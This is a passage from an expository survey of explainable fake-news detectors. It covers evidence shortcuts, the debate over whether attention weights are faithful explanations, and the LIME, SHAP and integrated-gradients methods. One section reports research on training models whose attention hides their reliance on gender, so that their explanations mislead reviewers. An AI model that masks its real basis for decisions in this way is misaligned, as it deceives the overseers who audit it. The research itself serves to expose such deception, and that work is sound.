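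They then built a test in which the wording of a claim gives no clue to the verdict. One original pair combines the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" with a passage about his years at Plato's Academy there. They added a pair with the opposite claim, "Aristotle did not visit Athens", and an invented passage in which he never went. Swapping the passages gives two more pairs, both refuted, so each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted. Three systems that scored between 81% and 86% on ordinary FEVER claims scored between 56% and 59% on this test.

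Schuster and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by giving more weight in training to examples that break the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". This raised BERT's accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new test but lowered it by 1.6 points on ordinary claims. The best of the later methods compared in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reached 66% on the new test and 84% on ordinary claims. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, because the invented passages contradict real facts, and a model that relied on facts about Aristotle learned in training would also do badly.

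### Language models and memory

A language model that is only prompted has less opportunity to learn the quirks of one dataset than a classifier trained on that dataset's labels. But it was trained on a large part of the web, including many published fact-checks, so it may already be inclined toward a particular verdict on the claim.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, repeated the withholding test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They used small samples from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims, and ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about climate with scientific abstracts. Only the evidence varied:

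| Input to the model | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 81.0% correct | 69.1% correct |
| Claim and passages found by a simple word-matching search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Claim and the dataset's own evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The passages clearly affected the model's answers, since poor ones reduced its correct answers on AVeriTeC by 27. Some of those errors may have been reasonable, because a model given irrelevant passages should answer "not enough information", which the scoring counts as wrong if the claim has a definite label. Good evidence made much less difference, adding four correct answers in one sample and one in the other. When a model can get 81% of verdicts right from the claim alone, a correct verdict with a suitable citation does little to show whether the citation affected the verdict.

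Other experiments show larger benefits from evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 53.2% of AVeriTeC verdicts right without evidence, while a system using a much smaller model and live web search got 76.4%. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Web search helped moderately, but supplying PolitiFact's own summaries of its fact-checks raised macro F1 by 233% on average. These summaries presumably come close to stating the verdict, which made the test easier, but the result still shows that language models use evidence well when it addresses the claim directly.

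The deletion tests by Deng and colleagues show that a detector can become more accurate while its verdicts come to depend much less on the evidence it cites. On FEVER, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B got 83% of verdicts right and kept 56% of that accuracy after the sentences it had cited were deleted. After further training on FEVER in the usual way, it got 96% right and kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion, and also after the fourth.

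Deng and colleagues attribute this persistence to memory. They have some direct support for this in the original model. As the evidence was deleted, its internal state tended to shift towards its state when judging claims from general knowledge. For the further-trained model, the give-away wording could explain much of the result. Deng and colleagues had left out claims labelled "not enough information", so the model had no reason to learn that answer and mostly had to choose between the other two labels. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) found that a model trained on FEVER claims without evidence chose correctly between those two labels 79% of the time. The further-trained Llama was right about 86% of the time after the deletions, so memory may explain fairly little of its accuracy.

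To fix this, they added a second copy of each training example, with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the correct answer. The resulting model was 95.7% accurate and kept less than 1% of that accuracy after the first deletion. Its verdicts now depended on the presence of relevant evidence, but it is less certain that they depended on its content, because a model could learn to check for a relevant sentence and then decide from the wording of the claim.

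Changing what the evidence says is a more direct test. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) describes how to do this by altering a passage's names or meaning so that it should lead to a different verdict. Such passages are hard to write well. When three people reviewed 100 of them, 12 failed the check on whether the new label fitted the altered passage.

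Testing models only on recent claims makes them rely less on memory but doesn't rule it out. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on Chinese claims and found that they performed especially poorly on claims newer than their training data. In one case, a model said a false report that a butcher in Jilin had killed 12 people was true, and cited a police report that did not exist. But *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) points out that a fact-check published after a model's training may concern a historical event or a long-standing policy, which the model can judge from its training data.

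The choice of evidence can also have little effect on the verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had a fact-checking system search for evidence using invented documents that supported the claim, refuted it or were neutral. About half of the evidence found was unique to each approach, yet the verdicts stayed largely the same. Perhaps the different sets of evidence all supported the same verdict, or perhaps the model gave them little weight. A reader could not determine which from a list of the retrieved documents.

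### Style and source

Detectors can also respond to how a text sounds. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewrote items so that, for example, false ones in the training data had a different emotional tone from true ones, then reversed the pattern in the test data. A BERT-based detector's average accuracy across 16 datasets fell from 78% to 9%. Detectors trained on the altered data also became reasonably good at classifying tone without being trained to do so. Two prompted language models lost only a few percentage points, but they had started at 54% and 59%, and they could not learn the misleading pattern because they were not trained on the altered data.

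Style can also mislead prompted models. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, 2026) changed the style of news articles but not their facts, then tested three small open models on them without further training. The models became far less accurate, and under the strongest attack they did worse than guessing, yet they were as confident as before. Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from sensational and emotional rewrites rather than neutral ones. The models' reliance on style came from their general training. All three have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest current models.

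The named source of a statement also matters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting descriptions of a fictional person or thing. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the descriptions to different sources. The models generally favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media users, which is reasonable as a rule of thumb. But repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. The task was question answering rather than fact-checking, but the result may be relevant to detectors that search the web, because they will often find one rumour copied across many pages. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* found that the length of the input and the position of the evidence within it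 also affected accuracy.

### How far the older results apply

Search snippets are poor evidence because they are often cut off in mid-sentence and many don't address the claim at all. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did better with the claim alone than with the claim and evidence together on MultiFC, the collection from which Hansen and colleagues took their data. On FEVER, where the evidence consists of relevant sentences from Wikipedia, the same type of model improved from 61.5% with the claim alone to 88.9% with both. The results of Hansen and colleagues therefore show that models trained on bad evidence may learn to use it for something other than checking the claim, not that such models are unable to use evidence.

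An evidence-only model may also succeed for a legitimate reason. Some snippets probably restate the claim and deny it. The filter removed only the site that had checked the claim, so another fact-checker's article could have remained. A snippet such as "No, the senator did not say this" justifies a verdict of "false" even when the model is not given the claim.

Shortcuts also vary between datasets. Usmanova and colleagues found that models given only the claim beat random guessing by 6.5 points of macro F1 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims written by experts, and by 26.7 points on ClimateCheck. On ClimateCheck, a simple model using only the words of the claim was right 60% of the time, while the top two systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which search for evidence, were right 40% of the time or less. Both systems beat the simple model on SciFact. A detector may not use a shortcut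 even where one exists, as the difference between BERT and the word-counting model showed.

The most general lesson of the older work still holds for current language models. A correct verdict accompanied by good evidence does not show that the model based the verdict on that evidence. The older work also found that a model can perform best without seeing the claim, but this remains largely untested on current models because recent experiments withhold or alter the evidence while keeping the claim.

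### What a faithful explanation would reveal

A faithful explanation of a detector that takes a shortcut should reveal the shortcut. For the FEVER classifier, it would point to "did not". For Hansen and colleagues' BERT model with both inputs, it would show that the snippets hardly mattered. If a language model judged a claim from memory, its explanation should not present a document it found afterwards as the reason for its verdict.

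Some systems already have the information needed to explain what a verdict is based on. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that first looks for evidence on the web. If it finds too little, it uses a language model's general knowledge, and if that also seems unreliable, it judges the emotional tone of the text. The fallbacks were added because three existing systems answered "not enough information" for between 33% and 50% of recent news items. But a "false" verdict based on tone deserves much less trust than one based on evidence, and readers can allow for this only if the explanation identifies the step that produced the verdict.

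In other detectors the shortcut is harder to expose. Methods that score each word's effect on the verdict can help find it, but a written justification may leave it out. Even an accurate highlight can mislead, because a reader who sees "did not" marked in a refuted claim will probably assume that the detector understood the negation and compared it with the evidence. To correct this impression, the explanation would also have to show that the verdict stays the same when the evidence is removed or reversed.

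## Attention weights as explanations

Many detectors build highlight explanations from attention weights, numbers that the model calculates while producing its verdict. The weights require no extra computation and seem easy to interpret, since the sentence with the largest weight should be the one that most influenced the verdict. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether that inference is sound.

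### How attention works

A neural network represents each sentence of an article as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes something about its content. To judge the whole article, it has to combine these vectors into one. With attention, the network gives each sentence a score *e* and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

*α*ᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*e*ⱼ)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The network multiplies each sentence's vector by its weight and adds the results.

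Suppose an article has three sentences: "The council met on Tuesday", "The mayor ordered every dog in the city destroyed" and "Residents gathered outside". If their scores are 0, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the sentences' vectors are (1, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 2), the weighted sum is about (2.8, 0.6). The final part of the network receives only this sum. A highlight explanation would mark the sentence about the dogs, which has two-thirds of the weight.

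That highlight could still be wrong. Suppose the final part of the network uses only the second number in the sum. The sentence about the dogs adds nothing to that number, which comes mostly from the sentence about the residents outside. The weights would also be uninformative if all three vectors were (3, 1), because any weights would then give the same sum. Real vectors are never quite identical, but many networks mix information from neighbouring words or sentences into each vector, which makes them more alike.

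### dEFEND: ranking sentences and comments

*dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) applied attention to news articles and the Twitter comments on them. For example, one article claimed that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians, and a commenter replied that a president has no power to do that. A good explanation would pick out both the claim and the reply.

The detector first encodes the text. A recurrent network, which processes words in order and carries information forward from one to the next, runs through each sentence in both directions. Attention over the words then produces a vector for the sentence. A second recurrent network runs through the sentence vectors, also in both directions, so that each one contains information about the surrounding sentences. Comments are shorter, so the detector uses only the word-level step for them.

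The detector then compares every comment with every sentence. If the columns of *S* are the sentence vectors and the columns of *C* are the comment vectors, the affinity matrix is

*F* = tanh(*C*ᵀ*W*ₗ*S*)

where *W*ₗ is a table of numbers learned in training and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. *F* has one entry for each pair of a comment and a sentence. Nobody tells the model which comments rebut which sentences. It has to learn useful affinities from the articles' "true" and "fake" labels alone.

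The next step is co-attention, in which the comments help determine the sentences' weights and the sentences help determine the comments' weights. For the sentences, the formulas are

*H*ₛ = tanh(*W*ₛ*S* + (*W*꜀*C*)*F*) and *a*ₛ = softmax(*w*ₛᵀ*H*ₛ)

Multiplying by *F* adds information from related comments to the representation of each sentence, and softmax turns the results into weights. The formulas for comments swap the roles of sentences and comments and transpose *F*. The detector forms one weighted sum of the sentences and another of the comments, joins the two and calculates the probability that the article is fake. As an explanation, it lists the sentences and comments with the largest weights.

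As a detector, dEFEND did well for its time. It correctly classified 90.4% of the PolitiFact stories in the test data, against 84.6% for the next best system, and 80.8% of the celebrity stories from the site GossipCop, against 77.2%.

### How Shu and colleagues evaluated the explanations

Shu and colleagues evaluated dEFEND's ranking of sentences by comparing it with a ranking from ClaimBuster, a program that scores sentences on whether they contain factual claims worth checking. The two rankings agreed fairly well on PolitiFact stories, with average precision above 0.8 out of 1 when a sentence next to the right one also counted as a match. But a true sentence can also be worth checking, and ClaimBuster's score doesn't measure what dEFEND relied on.

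American crowd workers evaluated the comments selected for 50 fake stories. For each story, three workers compared two lists of five comments, one from dEFEND and one from an older attention-based detector called HPA-BLSTM. They preferred dEFEND's list in 98 of 150 votes. Workers also rated, from 0 to 4, how well each comment explained why the story was false. On NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the best items first, dEFEND averaged 0.71 and HPA-BLSTM 0.55.

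These plausibility results show that dEFEND usually found comments that people considered better explanations, which might well help a reader. Neither evaluation tested whether the comments had affected the model's verdict.

The weights in the Iranian example give some reason for doubt. The comment about presidential powers ranked first, at 0.0160. A comment asking whether graft was an offence even for a former president had 0.0086, and the meaningless fragment "Walkaway from their" had 0.0080. Shu and colleagues count it as a success that the fragment ranked below the comment on graft, but the difference is only 0.0006, and the fragment ranked above a complete sentence expressing worry about where it would all end. The four comments together had less than 4% of the total weight on comments, so even if weight did measure influence, over 96% of the comments' influence would have come from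 other comments.

dEFEND also depends on the commenters being trustworthy, and Shu and colleagues left checking their credibility to future work. The detector has no evidence about presidential powers, so a confident but mistaken comment could receive just as much weight as a correct one. People could also post misleading comments on purpose. *Fake News Detection through Graph Comment Advanced Learning* (2020) warns that some commenters may belong to the "water navy", a Chinese term for people paid to post, and argues that their comments should count for less.

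### DeClarE and GCAN

*DeClarE* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used attention to check claims against web articles. It takes a relevant 100-word snippet from each article and weights each word based on the word itself and the average of the claim's word vectors. It combines the result with information about who made the claim and who published the article to give the claim a credibility score for each article. It then averages these scores and shades the words with the most weight as an explanation.

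In one example, the shaded words included "barely true" and "sketchy evidence", and the verdict was that the claim was false. These phrases sound like another fact-checker's conclusion, so the detector may have been repeating a verdict rather than weighing evidence. The shading is also imprecise, because the weight on a word multiplies a vector from a recurrent network, which contains information about the surrounding words too. If the word "evidence" is shaded, the effect may have come from the "no" in front of it. Popat and colleagues gave examples of explanations but did not evaluate them.

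*GCAN* (Lu and Li, 2020) is designed to detect fake tweets that people share without commenting. It applies co-attention to the words of a tweet and the profiles of the people who retweeted it, so its explanations highlight suspicious accounts as well as words. For a fake tweet about a Kansas patient at risk of Ebola, the words with the most attention weight included "breaking" and "strict". In another example, the suspicious accounts tended to be unverified and new, with short profile descriptions. These explanations may accurately describe how the model decides, even if it relies on a shortcut.

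GCAN's explanations also leave out much of the model. The final layer receives five vectors, and the explanations use the attention weights behind two of them. Another two come from a second co-attention step, which Lu and Li left out of the explanations because people could not easily interpret its features. The fifth summarises the sequence of retweeters without using attention. Even perfectly faithful weights would therefore explain only part of the verdict. Lu and Li supported the explanations only with case studies.

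### Shuffled and substituted weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the output. They tested both properties on models for tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and recognising diagnoses in hospital records. Most of their results concern recurrent networks that process text in both directions, which dEFEND also uses.

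Jain and Wallace compared how attention ranks words with rankings based on the effect of deleting a word and on the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes as the word's input changes. They measured agreement using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention and gradients had an average correlation of about 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler network that did not mix information between words, both figures were about 0.65. This supports the idea that mixing is the problem, although they caution that the other measures are not the ground truth either.

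"Attention is not Explanation" kept the trained model fixed and shuffled its attention weights among the words of each text 100 times. The output often hardly changed, even when one word had originally had most of the weight. The paper also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 (very negative) in both cases. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words determined the output and moving weight away from them changed it.

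A large attention weight on a word does not prove that the word caused the model's output. For fake news detectors, the evidence for this is indirect, because Jain and Wallace used their two news datasets to test topic classification rather than truth, and they left out models in which two inputs determine each other's weights, as in dEFEND and GCAN. Shuffling dEFEND's weights over sentences and comments would be a simple experiment, but Shu and colleagues did not report one.

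### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the model that calculates attention. No trained model had produced them, so it was unclear whether they were a real alternative explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a model's output can have more than one valid explanation. They proposed four tests of their own.

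One test of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions is to give every word the same weight and retrain the model. If it does as well as before, it didn't need attention, and there is little point in interpreting the weights. On the two news-topic datasets, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets from their later tests. The score fell more on diabetes records, from 0.775 to 0.706.

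Popat and colleagues had made a similar comparison by running DeClarE without attention. Adding attention raised macro F1 from 0.78 to 0.79 on Snopes claims and left it at 0.66 on PolitiFact claims, though another measure of accuracy improved slightly on both. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, DeClarE's shaded words are therefore weak evidence of what drove its verdicts. dEFEND performed worse without co-attention, but that version still had separate attention over sentences and over comments, so the comparison shows that linking the two helped but doesn't establish that the weights themselves mattered.

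Another test measures how much weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting points. The weights stayed much the same on short film reviews, but varied so much on records of patients without diabetes that Jain and Wallace's very different weights were no longer surprising. A platform that retrained its detector might therefore start showing readers different highlights for the same news article, even if the verdict stayed the same.

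The third test is whether the weights contain useful information. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple model that processes each word on its own and tried different attention weights in it. On long film reviews, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with fixed weights from the full recurrent model. The full model's weights therefore tended to identify informative words. But a word can be informative without the original model using it, and in fake news data a shortcut such as "did not" is also informative about the label.

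For the last test, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's outputs with different attention weights. Training minimised

TVD(*ŷ*₂, *ŷ*₁) − *λ* · KL(*α*₂ ‖ *α*₁)

where TVD measures the difference between the two models' outputs, KL measures the difference between their weights and *λ* sets the balance. On long film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. Its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Alternative weights can therefore come from a properly trained model, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found them harder to obtain than Jain and Wallace's method suggested. The new weights were poor guides for the simple model, whose score fell to 0.700.

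This last result doesn't settle whether attention weights are faithful either. The imitation is a different model that may reach the same outputs in a different way, so each set of weights could be faithful to its own model. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention weights should be cautious. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and neither removes the need for developers to test their own models.

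### Weights trained to mislead

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) considers a developer who wants to hide what a model uses. The researchers trained models with an added penalty for putting attention on chosen words. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data selected so that gender helped predict the answer. In an ordinary recurrent model, words such as "she" and "Mr" received about half the attention. Training with the penalty cut their share to less than 0.1%, but accuracy stayed at about 96%. A model given biographies without those words reached only 93%, so the penalised model was evidently still using gender.

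Three graduate students then examined the models' highlighted predictions. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. On average, they rated the trustworthiness of the misleading highlights at 2.67 out of 4, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. The sample was very small, but the difference in perceived gender influence was very large.

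Pruthi and colleagues also showed how the models did this. In a related task, they set the remaining attention on gender pronouns to zero, and a recurrent model still got over 99% of cases right because it had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A simpler model that could not pass information between words gave the pronouns larger vectors, so even a small weight had a large effect. dEFEND similarly passes information between neighbouring sentences, so one sentence could affect the verdict while another received the attention.

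This experiment shows that attention weights are poor evidence when the developer has a reason to hide what the model relies on. If a platform were accused of giving lower credibility scores to stories that mention a particular party, a highlight with no weight on the party's name would not disprove the accusation. The experiment doesn't show that dEFEND's weights are misleading, because ordinary detectors are not trained with the penalty it used.

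### Attention in recent detectors

Researchers continued to use attention weights as explanations despite the dispute. *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection* (2022) scored dEFEND's attention-based explanations by how many words they shared with reference explanations, which does not measure faithfulness. *Entity-Aware Dual Co-Attention Network for Fake News Detection* (2023) interprets predictions using co-attention, which links the article to users' comments and to descriptions of the people and things the article mentions. *EMIF* (2024) also presents the weights on sentences and comments as a source of interpretability.

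It is less clear how common this still is among detectors from 2025 and 2026. *MVAN* (2025) interprets the weights on a tweet's words and on the users who spread it, but the detector first appeared in a journal in 2021, so it is weak evidence of current practice. The paper reports, for example, that question marks and the word "investigating" had more weight in fake news. This comparison does not test whether changing them would change the verdict.

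Detectors built on large language models more often give written justifications. These models use attention internally, but they have no single, obvious list of weights to show a reader. Even the standard version of BERT, which is small by current standards, has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights in each, and Pruthi and colleagues manipulated those as well.

Developers of news detectors could adapt a test from research on fake speech. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compares the attention of fake-speech detectors with the effect of intervening on their inputs. For the same attention mechanism, the correlation between the two was 0.62 in one setting and −0.28 in another. The second correlation was not statistically significant, so there was no reason to call attention faithful in that setting. The model there consistently attended to one source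 of information even though removing that source reduced its errors. If news detectors behave similarly, a developer who found attention faithful on political stories would have to test it again before using it to explain verdicts on celebrity gossip.

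## Scoring words by their effect on the verdict

Attention weights come from inside the detector and may not reflect what determined the verdict. Another way to produce a highlight explanation is to change the input and measure how the output changes. The best-known methods of this kind, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, give each word a score that is positive if the word pushes the output towards "fake" and negative if it pushes the other way.

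Suppose a detector gives the invented headline "Shocking: hidden doctors" a 0.90 probability of being fake. The probability is 0.20 with no words, 0.60 with "shocking" alone and 0.40 with "hidden" alone. Adding "doctors" never changes it. Most of the credit for the verdict should therefore go to "shocking", some to "hidden" and none to "doctors".

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME is "model-agnostic" because it works with any detector, needing only the text and a way to get the detector's probability for other texts. It explains a verdict by giving each word a weight. To find the weights, it makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the detector on each copy, and fits a simple model that estimates the probability by adding up the weights of the words present.

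Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the detector's probability for an altered text *z*, and *g*(*z*′) is the simple model's estimate from a list *z*′ of the words present. The factor *π*(*z*) gives more weight to altered texts that resemble the original. The last term, Ω(*g*), penalises complexity, which for text means limiting the number of words in the explanation.

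The headline has only eight versions, so LIME could try them all. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting scores are 0.45 for "shocking", 0 for "doctors" and 0.25 for "hidden". If nearly all the weight goes to the full headline and the versions with one word missing, the scores become 0.50, 0 and 0.30. The scores change because "shocking" adds 0.40 on its own but 0.50 when "hidden" is present. The user's choice of *π* therefore affects the explanation. A full article has too many versions to try, so LIME takes a random sample, and two runs can give different scores.

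Ribeiro and colleagues showed how such scores can expose a shortcut. Their classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

LIME can only describe behaviour that depends on which words are present. It might highlight "POISONING" in the headline about children's water, but the highlight would not show whether the detector had responded to the word's meaning or to its capital letters. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that a simple sum may fit a complicated model badly. They suggest measuring the fit and showing the result to the user.

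### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is based on a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

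The sum covers every set *S* of words that excludes word *i*, and *M* is the number of words in the text. The fraction is the share of orderings of the *M* words in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

In half the orders, "shocking" comes before "hidden" and raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60. In the other half, it comes after "hidden" and raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.90. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.40 and 0.50, or 0.45. "Hidden" adds either 0.20 or 0.30, so its value is 0.25, and "doctors" gets 0. The values sum to 0.70, the difference between 0.20 and 0.90.

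Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that have it and two other properties. One is that absent features get a score of zero. The other is consistency, which means that if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much in every context, its score must not fall. They also show that LIME produces Shapley values if a version with *k* of the *M* words has the weight

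(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *k*) · *k* · (*M* − *k*) ]

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *M*. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, which forces the scores to add up correctly. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee this. With equal weights, for instance, its simple model would estimate 0.875 for the full headline instead of 0.90.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for a text of *M* words takes 2^*M* versions of it, which is over a million for 20 words, so programs use samples or other approximations. They also need a way to represent a missing word. Lundberg and Lee define the output for an incomplete text as the average output over everything that might fill the gaps, but many programs put a blank or a mask symbol in each gap.

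Single-word scores also don't show the effects of words in combination. "Shocking" and "hidden" add 0.10 more together than they would separately, but the Shapley values split this extra 0.10 equally between the two words, so it looks like part of each word's own effect. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from FEVER in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. Scoring each word separately can't show that the detector connected the two. Some newer methods address this by scoring pairs of words or longer passages.

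### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs access to the network itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to fix a problem with ordinary gradients. If a detector is already almost certain, slightly strengthening a decisive word may not change the output, and the word's gradient is then zero.

Their method starts from a neutral baseline, such as a blank text, and moves in a straight line to the real input, collecting the gradients along the way:

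IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

Here *F* is the network's output, *x* is the real input, *x*′ is the baseline and *α* is the fraction of the distance covered from *x*′ to *x*. Each word enters the network as a vector, so its score is the sum of the results for the numbers in its vector. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the real text and the baseline. Between 20 and 300 runs of the network are usually enough.

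For the headline, the result depends on how the detector responds to partly added words. Let *s* and *h* be the fractions of "shocking" and "hidden" that have been added, and suppose the output is 0.20 + 0.40*s* + 0.20*h* + 0.10*sh*, which matches all the probabilities given earlier. The gradient for *s* is 0.40 + 0.10*h*, which averages 0.45 along the path, and the gradient for *h* averages 0.25. These averages equal the Shapley values.

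The two methods can also disagree when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

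They had also argued that integrated gradients was the only method with certain desirable properties. Other researchers later found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of properties that only integrated gradients satisfies. These proofs help people choose a method, but someone still has to test how well its scores describe a particular detector.

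### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two common tests of faithfulness come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets and measures for evaluating explanations. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the detector's verdict when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

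sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Here *m* is the probability of the original verdict, *x* is the text and *r* is the set of highlighted words. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. For the headline, the scores are as follows:

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "shocking" and "hidden" | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |
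| "doctors" | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| "shocking" | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| all three words | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |

Highlighting the whole headline scores as well as the best highlight but doesn't show which words mattered, so a fair comparison has to control the length of the highlight. DeYoung and colleagues either set the length to the average for human highlights or averaged the scores for highlights of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

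Highlighting "shocking" and "hidden" faithfully shows which words influenced a detector that relies on tone. But neither word is evidence that the story is false, and the detector might be just as likely to flag an accurate report headed "Shocking inquiry finds hidden payments to doctors". As with "did not" in FEVER claims, an accurate highlight can mislead readers, who may take the marked words as reasons to disbelieve the story.

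*Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (2025) applied LIME and SHAP to a detector. Both methods marked "vaccine", "hoax" and "fake" as important, while LIME gave more emphasis to "microchip" in some posts. This agreement suggests only that these words influenced the output, though the paper takes it as support for the reliability of the detector's decisions. If "vaccine" pushes the detector towards a verdict of fake, the detector will also be biased against true stories about vaccines.

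LIME did well in DeYoung and colleagues' tests of a BERT-based model on FEVER. Removing its top words lowered the probability of the verdict by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.06 for gradients, 0.04 for attention and 0.03 for random words. Keeping only LIME's words lowered it by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for both attention and random words. This is further evidence against using attention as an explanation. The tests may favour LIME, however, because they delete words, which is also how LIME chooses them.

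### A comparison on fake news classifiers

Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski compared all three methods in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (March 2026), using two detectors trained on the ISOT dataset. The dataset contains 21,417 true articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. Most of the articles are from 2016 and 2017. One detector was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and the other was a CNN, a convolutional network that detects short patterns of neighbouring words.

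They removed words by replacing them with blanks, and measured comprehensiveness (which they call "completeness") and sufficiency. They also measured the average fall in the output as the top words were removed one at a time, the number of removals needed to change the verdict, and the running time.

| Detector and method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Average fall | Removals to change the verdict | Seconds |
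|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.9 | 24.3 |
| LSTM, LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| CNN, integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| CNN, LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| CNN, SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.9 | 1.3 |

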